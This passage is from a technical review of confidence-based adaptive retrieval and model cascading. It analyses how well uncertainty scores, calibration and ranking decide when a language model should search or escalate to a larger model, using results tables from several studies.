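A gate can look impressive if researchers compare it with a weak policy. *Retrieval as a Decision* tested a gate that decides whether to search based on the model's uncertainty over the first 20 tokens of a closed-book draft. Its abstract emphasises that the gate matches or improves on always searching while cutting retrieval by 70% to 90%. But with Qwen2.5-7B, always searching was worse than never searching on all three question sets below, so a gate could beat always searching just by searching rarely. The table gives exact-match accuracy in per cent, with the range across three ways of measuring uncertainty. PopQA consists of questions about obscure people and things.

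| Question set | Never search | Always search | Gates | Questions searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.8 | 57.6 | 61.8–62.2 | 0.6–33.8 |
| PopQA | 20.0 | 14.6 | 22.4–23.0 | 12.4–18.2 |
| Natural Questions | 38.8 | 37.4 | 38.6–39.6 | 1.2–30.4 |

Compared with never searching, the gates gained at most 1.4 points on TriviaQA and 0.8 on Natural Questions. On PopQA, the best gate searched for 12.4% of questions and gained 3.0 points, so searching must have raised accuracy by about 24 points on those questions. Searching for every PopQA question lowered accuracy by 5.4 points. The gate evidently picked out a small group of questions that benefited from searching far more than the rest did. However, the table shows selected thresholds from a wider sweep, so it may slightly overstate the gains.

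*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) covers the opposite case, where retrieval helps a lot on average. Always searching raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on TriviaQA by 17.8 percentage points. A gate that searched on 21.5% of the questions raised it by 7.9 points, about twice the 3.8 points expected from searching on a random 21.5%.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model, which reduced its ECE on TriviaQA from 0.255 to 0.050. With the fine-tuned model, the gate gained 8.3 points by searching for 19.4% of questions. The researchers attribute the higher gain per search to better calibration, but fine-tuning also raised the AUROC from 0.829 to 0.908, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes. The fine-tuned model also gained more from retrieval in general, 19.8 points when it always searched. The gate's advantage over random selections of the same size barely changed, from 2.1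 times their gain before fine-tuning to 2.2 times after it.

Fine-tuning made the threshold much easier to use. Before fine-tuning, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 raised the share of questions searched only from 25% to 31%, because the model's scores clustered near the ends of the scale. Afterwards, the same change raised the share from 1.6% to 83.5%, so a developer could set almost any search rate with a round-number threshold.

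### Seven settings with a limit on passages

Dong and colleagues focused their study on comparing policies with the same retrieval budget. They capped the average number of passages per question and let each policy read zero, one or five for any given question. Their baseline is the best policy that meets the same cap without using any information about the individual question. It can read the same number of passages every time or choose among the options at random. With a cap of half a passage, for example, it can read one passage for a random half of the questions.

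The gate ranked questions by the average log-probability of the tokens in the closed-book answer. The researchers chose all policies on one part of the data and scored them on the rest. Their seven main settings had about 2,000 questions each. These settings used two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, and questions from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and MS MARCO, a collection of search engine queries.

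The passages came either from a small pool assembled for each question or from an index of 3.5 million Wikipedia passages, and the two sources had very different effects. The table shows how often reading five passages rescued a wrong answer or harmed a right one, as a percentage of all questions. The pool rows come from smaller runs with slightly different pools, and some of the rates are calculated from the accuracies and headroom that Dong and colleagues report.

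| Model and question set | Source | Questions | Rescues | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, TriviaQA | pool | 591 | 27.3 | 5.6 |
| 8B, Natural Questions | pool | 600 | 46.6 | 2.8 |
| 8B, MS MARCO | pool | 600 | 19.0 | 2.2 |
| 8B, TriviaQA | Wikipedia | 1,997 | 14.7 | 13.2 |
| 8B, Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 2,000 | 17.0 | 8.4 |
| 32B, TriviaQA | Wikipedia | 1,997 | 9.2 | 15.8 |
| 32B, Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 2,000 | 12.3 | 12.5 |

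In the main runs, passages from the pools did even less harm, spoiling 2.1% to 3.7% of answers. When retrieval carries no penalty, the headroom is the smaller of the rescue and harm rates, so it is very small on the pools. On Wikipedia, rescues and harms are both common. The 32B model is less accurate on TriviaQA with five Wikipedia passages than with none.

The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the adaptive policy gained over the best simple policy under the same cap.

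| Model and question set | Source | Cap of half a passage | Cap of two passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, TriviaQA | pool | +7.5 | +1.1 |
| 8B, Natural Questions | pool | +5.4 | +0.2 |
| 8B, MS MARCO | pool | +2.1 | 0.0 |
| 8B, TriviaQA | Wikipedia | +3.7 | +5.1 |
| 8B, Natural Questions | Wikipedia | +2.9 | +0.6 |
| 32B, TriviaQA | Wikipedia | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| 32B, Natural Questions | Wikipedia | +1.2 | +3.5 |

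With a cap of half a passage per question, the adaptive policy won in all seven settings, and every gain was statistically clear. It gained most on the TriviaQA pools, where harm was rare. Under such a tight cap, any simple policy leaves many questions without a passage that would have corrected the answer, so even a rough ranking is useful. A perfect allocation would have gained between 10.5 and 23.6 points, depending on the setting, and the adaptive policy's rough ranking achieved between 8% and 35% of that.

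With two passages per question, most of these gains shrank or vanished. The clear exception was the 8B model on TriviaQA with Wikipedia, where the adaptive policy did better than using any fixed number of passages for every question. It skipped retrieval for 61% of questions, which mostly preserved answers that the model already had right.

The same model gained almost nothing on Natural Questions with Wikipedia, although a perfect allocation could have added 14.3 points. Retrieval raised overall accuracy there from 23.7% to 32.3%, so skipping retrieval on randomly chosen questions would lower accuracy. The ranking had to make up that loss before it could produce any gain.

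The 32B model's gain of 3.5 points on Natural Questions depends heavily on how answers were scored. Dong and colleagues counted an answer as right if it contained the reference answer, and this model gave longer answers when it used passages. The gain fell to 0.6 points for exact matches and 0.4 for F1. The adaptive policy also used more passages per question than the simple policy (1.93 versus 0.79), because adding passages did not improve the simple policy's results. By contrast, the 8B model's gain on TriviaQA was about 5 points by all three measures.

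### Whether to read, and how much

Confidence was much more useful for deciding whether to retrieve than for deciding how many passages to read. Among questions whose correctness changed when the model went from no passages to one, Dong and colleagues measured how well low confidence separated the answers that the passage corrected from those it made wrong. The AUROC was between 0.63 and 0.74. For questions whose correctness changed between one passage and five, it was between 0.44 and 0.58, and in most settings they could not distinguish it from chance.

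The difference makes sense because a model that is confident without any passages is usually right, so a first passage can correct few answers and may make some right answers wrong. But once the model has read a passage, its original confidence is out of date. Chhikara likewise concludes that even a calibrated score does not estimate the expected benefit of another retrieval.

(These AUROCs leave out every question that a passage doesn't change, including the hopeless ones that both answers get wrong. A gate can waste much of its budget on those without lowering this AUROC at all.)

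On the Natural Questions and MS MARCO pools, choosing better between one passage and five could have gained 8.8 and 6.5 points at a cap of two passages, but using confidence to choose achieved none of this gain. Reading two or three passages for every question worked at least as well as the adaptive policy. The search engine's similarity scores were a better guide to how many passages to read on those pools, with AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.61, but they are available only after a search and did not help on the TriviaQA pools or on Wikipedia.

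Dong and colleagues also tested whether better calibration would change any of these results. They fitted a logistic map from each confidence score to the probability that the closed-book answer was right. For the 8B model on Natural Questions, this cut the ECE from 0.646 to 0.031 and the Brier score from 0.586 to 0.165. But it changed no decisions on held-out questions in any of the 50 combinations of setting and signal they compared. It couldn't have, because the thresholds were quantiles and the map preserved the order of the scores.

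### Paying for the first answer

All the gains so far leave out the computation needed to get the score. In the experiment with the three commercial models, using the gate instead of always searching cut the number of passages read by 20% but raised token use by 28%, from an average of 1,202 per question to 1,540.

Dong and colleagues measured how much time retrieval adds, running one question at a time on a single H100 GPU. On TriviaQA, the 8B model took an average of 107 milliseconds to answer closed-book and 132 milliseconds to search Wikipedia and answer with one passage. The difference is small because generating the answer takes most of the time, at about 27 milliseconds per token, and reading a longer prompt adds little.

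As with escalation, a gate saves time only if the share of questions where it skips retrieval exceeds the time for a first answer divided by the time for an answer with retrieval. A first answer takes 107 milliseconds and an answer with one passage takes 132, so the gate has to skip retrieval on more than 81% of questions to be faster than always reading one passage. Always reading five passages takes 201 milliseconds, so to be faster than that, the gate has to skip retrieval on more than 53%.

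Dong and colleagues then compared the adaptive policy with the best simple policy that took the same average time. The gains below are again in percentage points, and the caps apply only to the adaptive policy.

| Model and question set | Source | Cap of half a passage | Cap of two passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, TriviaQA | pool | −6.1 | −3.0 |
| 8B, Natural Questions | pool | −16.2 | −3.3 |
| 8B, MS MARCO | pool | −6.2 | −0.4 |
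| 8B, TriviaQA | Wikipedia | +3.1 | +4.4 |
| 8B, Natural Questions | Wikipedia | −2.5 | −2.7 |
| 32B, TriviaQA | Wikipedia | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| 32B, Natural Questions | Wikipedia | +1.1 | +3.2 |

Four of the seven gains at half a passage became losses. On the pools, a developer with time for a closed-book answer would do better to use that time to read a passage for every question. The other three gains shrank only slightly. In those settings the adaptive policy skipped retrieval for most questions (60% to 86% at the larger cap), so the closed-book answer usually replaced the longer procedure instead of adding to it.

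The comparison slightly favours the simple policies, because Dong and colleagues picked the best one with hindsight, but correcting for this changed the results by at most 0.8 points. The time and money spent on retrieval matter more. They assumed a fast local search that took 18 to 27 milliseconds, but a developer who pays for each search, or waits a second for it, would gain more by skipping one. Retrieving fewer passages may then be worthwhile even when it doesn't reduce the model's computing time.

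A score that takes less time to compute would also help. The 20-token draft in *Retrieval as a Decision* saves time if answers are long, but it would have taken longer than the closed-book answers that Dong and colleagues timed at 107 milliseconds, which could only have been about four tokens long.

Even with longer answers, the reported savings are uncertain. *Retrieval as a Decision* estimates that the draft adds about 50 milliseconds, yet one of its gates added 0.88 seconds per question on TriviaQA while searching for only 2.8% of questions. Always searching added 3.46 seconds, so the gate's searches should have added about 0.1 seconds on average. Together, the draft and the searches account for only about 0.15 of the 0.88 seconds.

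### Specialist medical questions

*Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* argues that confidence stops working where a system most needs retrieval. The study tested Qwen2.5-32B on 500 questions from each of three medical question sets. MedXpertQA, the hardest, has specialist-level questions with ten possible answers. The last two columns give the gain from always retrieving, in percentage points. One shows the paper's stated figure, and the other is calculated from its counts of questions that retrieval helped and hurt.

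| Question set | Closed-book accuracy (%) | AUROC | Stated gain | Gain from counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 72.2 | 0.781 | +2.4 | +1.2 |
| MMLU-Pro, medical questions | 80.8 | 0.891 | −1.4 | −0.4 |
| MedXpertQA | 14.8 | 0.506 | +11.2 | +10.6 |

The counts don't match the stated gains, but both show that retrieval clearly helped on MedXpertQA and made little difference on the other two sets. On MedQA, chance could explain the difference.

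The paper refers to AUROC as "calibration", so its finding that calibration collapses on hard questions is about discrimination. The researchers tried five ways of correcting the scores on MedXpertQA, and the best raised the AUROC only to 0.507. One of the five preserves the order of the scores by design, so it could not have improved the AUROC, and its failure is not evidence that the signal is missing. The failure of all five kinds of confidence score they tried is stronger evidence.

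Guessing may explain part of the result. Suppose the model knows some answers and picks at random among the ten options for the rest. At 14.8% accuracy, it would know only about 5% of the answers, and nearly two thirds of its right answers would be lucky guesses. Even a score that perfectly detected what the model knew could not separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones, so its AUROC would be only about 0.68. The measured AUROC of 0.506 is still well below that. Its uncertainty is roughly ±0.07 because there are only 74 right answers to rank.

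Results from newer models suggest that guessing isn't the whole explanation. The researchers asked five of them to state their confidence on 200 questions from each set. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 41.0% of the MedXpertQA questions correctly, far more than it would have by guessing, but its AUROC was 0.408, which means its right answers tended to have lower confidence than its wrong ones. Qwen3.7-Plus did best, with an accuracy of 57.5% and an AUROC of 0.614, compared with an AUROC of 0.869 on MedQA. The comparison covers only closed-book accuracy and AUROC, so it doesn't show how much retrieval would help the newer models.

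The weak confidence signal on MedXpertQA matters little if the system can retrieve for every question. Retrieval hurt only 13 of the 500 answers, so a perfect gate could beat always retrieving by only 2.6 points. A perfect gate could gain slightly more, 3.4 points, on MedQA, where the paper finds a good signal and little use for retrieval.

The rule that expected benefit must exceed cost also explains why always retrieving worked so well on MedXpertQA. For a group of questions, Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, writes it as

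$$er - (1-e)h > c,$$

where $e$ is the share of closed-book answers that are wrong, $r$ the share of those that retrieval corrects, $h$ the share of right answers that it spoils and $c$ the cost of a retrieval.

On MedXpertQA, retrieval corrected about 15% of wrong closed-book answers and made about 18% of right ones wrong. If those rates held at every level of confidence, retrieval would improve accuracy in any group of questions where more than 53% of the closed-book answers were wrong. Overall, 85% were wrong, so a gate would need a strong signal to find any group whose accuracy retrieval would lower. On MedQA, the cutoff is 22% and 28% of the answers were wrong, so even a moderately good score could identify questions where retrieval was more likely to do harm than good.

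The choice of questions matters much more when retrieval is limited. If the system could retrieve for only 100 of the 500 MedXpertQA questions, choosing at random would add about 11 right answers. Knowing exactly which closed-book answers were wrong would add only 15 or 16, because retrieval fixes so few of them. A gate that could predict which wrong answers retrieval would fix would add 66. So even perfect self-knowledge would have been a poor way to choose among these questions. The paper's advice to retrieve by default is reasonable when searches use few resources and rarely do harm, but it doesn't help a developer who has to ration them.

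### Budget, harm and the strength of the signal

These results are consistent once we account for the budget, the harm rate and the quality of the ranking. When the budget is below one passage per question, a ranking that beats chance is enough to save passages. With a larger budget, a gate can help only by preventing retrieval from spoiling answers, which requires that retrieval spoil a good number of them and that the score predict which ones.

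Dong and colleagues' data support this. Across 22 settings, including 15 smaller ones, they compared the actual gain at two passages per question with the gain possible from perfect choices. The actual gain closely followed the possible gain from choosing which questions to skip (rank correlation 0.81), but not the possible gain from choosing between one passage and five (−0.20). The settings share many questions and models, so the contrast between the correlations matters more than their exact values.

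Dado and colleagues also found that gates generally helped more when the search was worse. Their gates used a predictor trained on the benefit of retrieval itself, and kept the retrieved passages only if the predictor predicted an improvement. The gain over always using the passages was generally larger with BM25, the keyword search, than with a neural search method that returned better passages.

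The predictor Internal Prober reads the model's internal state twice before the model writes anything, once with the question alone and once with the passages added. In 34 of 36 comparisons, its predictions correlated more strongly with the actual benefit of the passages than did a simpler measure of how much the passages reduce the model's uncertainty. Part of the advantage comes from training on 24,000 labelled questions per question set, whereas the uncertainty measure needed no training.

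In a test of a 10-billion-parameter Falcon model with BM25 retrieval, with GPT-4o judging the answers, the best version of Internal Prober raised the average score on Natural Questions from 0.477 with passages for every question to 0.501. Choosing perfectly when to use passages would have scored 0.558. Internal Prober captured about 30% of the possible gain on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, but only 8% on HotpotQA. Predicting benefit directly therefore also misses most of the possible gain.

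A developer can measure the rescue and harm rates on a labelled sample before building a gate, but a small sample may not be enough to choose a policy. Dong and colleagues simulated this choice with samples of 400 questions, picking the fastest policy whose accuracy was within one point of the best fixed policy. On the TriviaQA and Natural Questions pools, where using five passages was clearly best, this almost always chose the right policy. For the 8B model on TriviaQA with Wikipedia, where a gate could help most, the chosen policy lost more than one point of accuracy on the remaining questions in 56% of 200 trials. A more cautious rule cut that to 10%.

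Sethi describes another problem with small tests. A gate that only corrects wrong answers can't change more outcomes than there are wrong answers. One of Sethi's own tests replaced doubtful answers with new samples instead of retrieving. The gate could reach only four wrong answers, but a statistically clear result required at least six changes, so even a perfect gate would have failed the test. In another of Sethi's tests, a score separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.990, but the system that used it made 4.32 times as many model calls and ended with the same outcomes.

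## Does better-calibrated confidence make escalation cheaper or more accurate?

Better confidence scores can make escalation much cheaper, but better calibration is seldom the reason. In most of the experiments below, the saving came from better ranking, a finer scale of scores or a small model that had become better at the task. Calibration itself mattered mainly when a gate compared two models' scores. Beating the strong model's accuracy is harder than saving money, because the weak model has to be right where the strong one is wrong.

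On the questions that a gate escalates, the cascade gives the strong model's answer. Any difference between the two must therefore arise on the questions the gate keeps:

$$\text{cascade accuracy} - \text{strong model's accuracy} = \text{harms avoided} - \text{rescues missed}.$$

A harm is avoided when a question is left with the weak model, which gets it right, and the strong model would have got it wrong. A rescue is missed when the weak model gets such a question wrong and the strong model would have got it right. The cascade is as accurate as the strong model when avoided harms and missed rescues are equally common. A developer can reach that point with less escalation by ranking the questions better or by making the weak model more accurate, and many papers report a figure that combines both effects.

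### Confidence tokens and a 70B model

Chuang and colleagues report such a figure for Self-REF, their method of training confidence tokens. A small model first answers a set of training questions. The researchers add a "confident" token to each right answer and an "unconfident" token to each wrong one, then fine-tune the model on these labeled answers. They exclude the text of the wrong answers from the training signal, so the model learns to label those answers "unconfident" without learning to produce them.

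They then measured the share of questions each method had to escalate to match Llama 3 70B. Each cell below gives that share for Llama 3 8B, followed by the ECE and the Brier score. A share of 100% means the method had to escalate every question.

| Score | MMLU | OpenbookQA | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 100%, 0.217, 0.333 | 75%, 0.148, 0.311 | 92%, 0.047, 0.307 | 100%, 0.069, 0.331 |
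| Probability of "Yes" when asked if confident | 100%, 0.466, 0.397 | 95%, 0.291, 0.415 | 100%, 0.107, 0.384 | 100%, 0.090, 0.470 |
| Token probability, original model | 100%, 0.347, 0.418 | 90%, 0.225, 0.496 | 90%, 0.027, 0.292 | 100%, 0.108, 0.736 |
| Token probability, fine-tuned model | 90%, 0.081, 0.206 | 70%, 0.095, 0.238 | 70%, 0.055, 0.256 | 80%, 0.059, 0.265 |
| Self-REF | 39%, 0.040, 0.320 | 49%, 0.090, 0.254 | 65%, 0.019, 0.400 | 40%, 0.066, 0.278 |

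Self-REF needed the least escalation on all four datasets and had the lowest ECE on three. On MMLU, it needed 39% escalation, while the fine-tuned model's token probability needed 90% despite having a much better Brier score than Self-REF. On GSM8K, the original model's token probability had half the ECE of the fine-tuned model's, but it needed 90% escalation and the fine-tuned model's needed 70%. Chuang and colleagues conclude that better calibration does not guarantee better routing.

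The table's ECE and Brier columns can't both follow the usual definitions, so the Brier scores need some caution. Where a score is $p$ and the actual accuracy is $q$, the mean squared error is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. The first term is at most $|p-q|$ and the second at most 0.25, so a Brier score cannot exceed 0.25 plus the unbinned ECE. Binning loosens this limit slightly, but with five or more bins of equal width, the limit still rules out the table's combination of a 0.019 ECE and a 0.400 Brier score for Self-REF on GSM8K. Perhaps the Brier scores add up errors over several possible answers.

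The escalation figures have a different problem, because a small model that knows more can answer more questions without escalating even if its confidence is no better. Chuang and colleagues fine-tuned the small model on questions from each set but left the 70B model as it was, to imitate a developer who can't afford to train a large model. They suggest that fine-tuning taught the small model facts that the large one lacked, and that the cascade also gained from combining two models that make different mistakes. In one of their examples, the small model confidently and correctly answers a question about a philosopher's view of torture that the 70B model gets wrong.

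The GSM8K comparison is therefore weak evidence against calibration, because only one of its two scores came from a fine-tuned model. The MedQA comparison is fairer because both Self-REF and the fine-tuned token probability used trained models. Their ECEs were 0.066 and 0.059, and they needed 40% and 80%, respectively. However, the models were trained separately and may have differed in accuracy.

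Another test in the paper suggests that much of the benefit depended on training with similar questions. When the researchers trained Self-REF on OpenbookQA and used it on MMLU, Llama 3 8B had to escalate 70% of the questions, up from about 40%. They call the loss slight, which describes Mistral 7B (70% to 75%) much better than Llama. The transferred model lacked both the MMLU facts and practice at judging its MMLU answers, so the test doesn't show which mattered more.

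A weak model's accuracy also affects how we interpret the educational assessment cascades in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*. The table shows each small model's confidence measures, how well the small and large models agree with human raters, and the cascade's results. Agreement is measured with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance.

| Small model | AUROC | ECE | Kappa, small and large model | Escalated | Cascade's kappa minus large model's |
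|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.857 | 0.042 | 0.783, 0.819 | 7% | −0.017 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.757 | 0.073 | 0.677, 0.770 | 47% | −0.007 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.678 | 0.097 | 0.740, 0.810 | 13% | −0.026 |

AUROC and ECE rank the three models in the same order, so we can't tell from this comparison which metric mattered. GPT-5.4 nano's heavy escalation is more likely due to the larger kappa gain its cascade needed than to underconfidence, which is the paper's explanation. The thresholds came from a search over labelled data, so raising all of nano's scores would have raised its threshold too. The search accepted any cascade within 0.02 of the large model's kappa, so the Claude cascade had to raise kappa by only 0.016, while the GPT cascade had to raise it by 0.073. The Gemini model used only three different confidence values, so the search had very few thresholds to choose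 from.

### Teaching a model to use the whole scale

The largest reduction in escalation comes from CalibSFT, a training stage for models that reason before answering and then state their confidence. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that three open models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses, and mostly stated high confidence even when their answers were wrong.

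Reinforcement learning can reward accurate confidence. One of the methods they tested, RLCR, uses the same reward as the experiment by Guo and colleagues. But this kind of training learns only from the values that the model actually produces. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that it states value $i$, $u_i$ the expected reward for doing so and $J$ its average reward. The training signal for that value is

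$$\pi_i(u_i - J).$$

If the model states the best confidence value only once in a thousand responses, the factor $\pi_i$ makes the training signal for that value tiny. The model can improve its average calibration by moving between a few values it states often, without learning to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. In an RLCR run, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise.

CalibSFT comes before the reinforcement learning. The researchers sampled 50 responses to each training question and gave each response a confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own result (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). If 20 of the 50 are correct, the correct responses get a target of 0.7 and the wrong ones 0.2, so the average over all 50 is 0.4, the same as the success rate. They then drew equal numbers of examples at each target value. The model learned to state the target after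 every response, but it learned the reasoning only from the correct responses.

Wang and colleagues tested escalation on 4,828 mathematics questions, with versions of Qwen3-8B as the small model and Qwen3.7-Flash as the strong one. They chose the threshold on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. To choose it, they used the Clopper-Pearson bound to keep missed rescues below 1% or 2% of all questions. The table gives results for four kinds of reinforcement learning, first without CalibSFT and then with it. The last three columns are averages over the eight question sets, and the final column shows how often the model gave its most common score.

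| Method | Escalated, 1% limit | Escalated, 2% limit | ECE | AUROC | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 65.0% → 60.3% | 45.9% → 39.2% | 0.145 → 0.086 | 0.82 → 0.86 | 33% → 13% |
| ReDoubt | 67.4% → 55.3% | 43.1% → 36.3% | 0.169 → 0.143 | 0.81 → 0.87 | 43% → 9% |
| CoCA | 98.7% → 71.7% | 98.7% → 51.2% | 0.200 → 0.185 | 0.81 → 0.86 | 56% → 14% |
| DCPO | 82.9% → 77.4% | 82.9% → 33.3% | 0.122 → 0.104 | 0.78 → 0.85 | 59% → 22% |

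With DCPO, CalibSFT cut escalation from 82.9% to 33.3% under the 2% limit. Lower calibration error doesn't explain the drop well, because DCPO's ECE hardly changed, and RLCR had the largest improvement in ECE but the smallest reduction in escalation. The threshold also depended on how the scores ordered the questions, so rescaling the old scores would have made almost no difference to escalation.

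Ranking did improve, but probably the finer scale did as much for DCPO. A gate has to treat all questions with the same score alike. Without CalibSFT, well over half of DCPO's responses shared one score, and the gate escalated exactly as many questions under the 2% limit as under the 1% limit. Keeping the next group of questions would apparently have broken both limits. With CalibSFT the gate could keep part of that group. Under the 1% limit it could keep much less of it, and the saving was only 5.5 points. (ReDoubt also used very few values, but their positions happened to suit both limits better.)

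In the DCPO comparison, the small model's accuracy barely changed, from 64.7% to 64.8%, so this saving doesn't come from extra knowledge, though Self-REF's may. With the other three methods, accuracy rose by 1 to 2 points.

Escalating less sometimes reduced accuracy. Under the 2% limit, the RLCR cascade escalated 6.7 percentage points fewer questions with CalibSFT, but its accuracy was 82.5% instead of 83.3%. Always escalating gave 82.6%. The limit counts missed rescues but not avoided harms, so a gate with a finer scale can get closer to the limit and lose accuracy that the coarser gate kept. DCPO did slightly better on both escalation and accuracy, with accuracy rising from 82.6% to 82.8%.

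The test questions are also close to the training data, which was mathematical. On eight sets of general questions, CalibSFT without reinforcement learning cut the original model's ECE from 0.469 to 0.255 but lowered its AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61. A gate with a tuned threshold would lose more from the lower AUROC than it would gain from the lower ECE. Adding reinforcement learning raised the AUROC to between 0.63 and 0.74, depending on the method.

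### Comparing two models' scores

Calibration is more clearly useful if the gate compares the two models' scores, as the optimal rule requires, because the difference between two scores is only meaningful if both are on the same scale.

Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know When They Do Not Know Calibration, Cascading, and Cleaning*, built a gate that uses this difference without running the large model on every new question. They ran both models on a labelled sample, calibrated each model's confidence and sorted the questions into 15 equal groups by the small model's score. For each group, they subtracted the small model's average confidence from the large model's. The small model answers each new question first, and the gate escalates the question to the large model if the small model's score falls in a group where the large model's average confidence was much higher.

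An invented example shows how calibration can change which questions are escalated first. In one group of questions, the small model's average confidence score is 0.90 and the large model's is 0.95, but their accuracies are 0.50 and 0.85. In a second group, the scores are 0.60 and 0.80, and the accuracies are 0.45 and 0.55. The large model's advantage in raw scores is 0.05 in the first group and 0.20 in the second, so a gate using those scores escalates the second group first. Its advantage in accuracy is 0.35 in the first group and only 0.10 in the second, so the first group should go first. Recalibrating each model's scores to match its accuracy corrects the order, even though each model still scores the first group higher than the second.

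With Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, the calibrated gate beat the uncalibrated one at every escalation rate on all five question sets, which covered programming, mathematics, science and general knowledge. It also beat a trained router. Averaged over all escalation rates, the calibrated gate recovered about 70% of the accuracy gap between the two models on MMLU and 75% on GSM8K, compared with 50% for random escalation. Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and measuring the accuracy of answers with similar scores worked about equally well.

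This is good evidence that calibration can improve decisions, but it leaves out two comparisons a developer would want. The first is with an ordinary gate that escalates the small model's least confident answers. Hao and colleagues compared calibrated and raw differences, so a gate that doesn't use the difference might have done as well. The second is with a gate that uses the labelled sample to count how often each model is right in each group, which would estimate the advantage directly, without confidence scores from the large model.

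*Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (Warren and Dras, 2025) did include the ordinary gate. The study used a small Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters and a large one with 70 billion on five sets of multiple-choice questions. A tiny third model predicted from each question how likely the large model was to answer it correctly. A classifier combined that prediction with signals from the small model's internal layers to find questions that the small model would get wrong and the large model would get right.

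The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each gate gained over random escalation, averaged over all escalation rates. "Binned entropy" measures how widely the small model spreads its probability over the options, then replaces the result with the accuracy on similar questions. The last row uses the large model's real confidence in place of the tiny model's prediction, which a working cascade could not do.

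| Gate | BoolQ | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MMLU | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the top option | 1.2 | 4.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| Binned entropy | 1.0 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| Internal layers | 2.5 | 5.0 | 3.8 | 1.5 | 5.4 |
| Internal layers and predicted large-model confidence | 2.1 | 5.2 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 5.3 |
| Internal layers and real large-model confidence | 2.0 | 5.2 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 6.4 |

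Binned entropy had an ECE of zero on every set because its scores are the measured accuracies of the bins. The top option's probability had ECEs from 0.03 to 0.19, but it had a higher AUROC and led to better escalation decisions on all five sets. BoolQ questions have only two answers, so entropy and top probability should rank them identically. Binned entropy's worse results there must come from the binning, which gave the same score to questions with different entropies.

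Predicting the large model's confidence doubled the ordinary gate's gain on MMLU but didn't help on BoolQ or CommonsenseQA. The full system escalated 15% to 34% of questions to match the accuracy of an ordinary gate that escalated 40%. Warren and Dras estimate that this reduced total computation by 10% to 42%. The reduction came from a score trained to predict rescues, and the internal layers alone accounted for a good part of the improvement in ranking.

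### When the strong model fails too

All these gates depend on the strong model correctly answering the questions they send it. In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested this in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. They paired a small model of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters with a larger one of 3 to 4 billion from the same family. The score was the gap between the probabilities of the top two options.

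The table gives percentages of all questions, except for the AUROC, which measures how well low confidence identifies rescues. The rescue and harm rates follow from the accuracies the paper reports for each model and for a perfect gate. The last column shows how many points were gained by escalating the half of the questions chosen by the gate instead of a random half.

| Question set and family | Small model right | Large model right | Rescues | Harms | AUROC for rescues | Gain over random |
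|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele, Qwen3 | 48.7 | 74.5 | 30.7 | 4.9 | 0.67 | +4.7 |
| Belebele, Gemma 3 | 39.0 | 71.6 | 39.3 | 6.6 | 0.59 | +2.7 |
| Belebele, Llama 3.2 | 36.9 | 63.5 | 35.5 | 8.9 | 0.57 | +1.4 |
| SIB-200, Qwen3 | 75.3 | 84.3 | 12.6 | 3.6 | 0.80 | +3.5 |
| SIB-200, Gemma 3 | 53.6 | 86.2 | 35.2 | 2.6 | 0.61 | +2.5 |
| SIB-200, Llama 3.2 | 57.4 | 83.2 | 30.6 | 4.8 | 0.70 | +5.6 |
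| MMLU-ProX-Lite, Qwen3 | 20.8 | 29.3 | 15.4 | 6.9 | 0.50 | −0.2 |
| MMLU-ProX-Lite, Gemma 3 | 15.7 | 26.0 | 17.9 | 7.7 | 0.49 | −1.0 |
| MMLU-ProX-Lite, Llama 3.2 | 14.8 | 23.6 | 17.9 | 9.1 | 0.54 | +1.1 |

Confidence was useful for reading comprehension (Belebele) and topic classification (SIB-200). On MMLU-ProX-Lite, a set of harder knowledge and reasoning questions, it was about as good as chance, and only Llama's small gain was statistically clear.

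The large model's failures explain part of this. On MMLU-ProX-Lite, both models were wrong on about two thirds of the questions, so escalating most of the small model's mistakes didn't produce a correct answer. But a perfect gate could still have led to corrected answers on 15% to 18% of all questions. Hossen and colleagues therefore also point to the small model's confidence, which didn't pick out the mistakes that the large model could correct.

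The results for the most confident fifth of answers suggest that the families failed in different ways. Qwen3's small model was right on 37% of those questions and 21% overall, so its confidence carried some information about its own answers but didn't identify rescues. Llama's small model was right on 14% of its most confident fifth and 15% overall, so high confidence didn't make an answer more likely to be right. A better self-knowledge score might help the Llama gate, but the Qwen gate needs information about the large model.

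On MMLU-ProX-Lite, the large model also incorrectly answered between a third and three fifths of the questions that the small one had answered correctly, compared with 5% to 8% on SIB-200. Many of the small models' correct answers on MMLU-ProX-Lite were probably lucky guesses, since its questions have up to ten options.

When the gate escalated a quarter of the questions, the cascades took 28% to 58% less time than running the large model on every question. When it escalated half, they took 1% to 32% less time, partly because the low-confidence questions sometimes had long inputs. The gate also escalated questions in some languages more often than in others, and in one case the highest and lowest rates differed by 30 percentage points. Escalating the same share of questions in every language made no clear difference to overall accuracy in seven of the nine cases.

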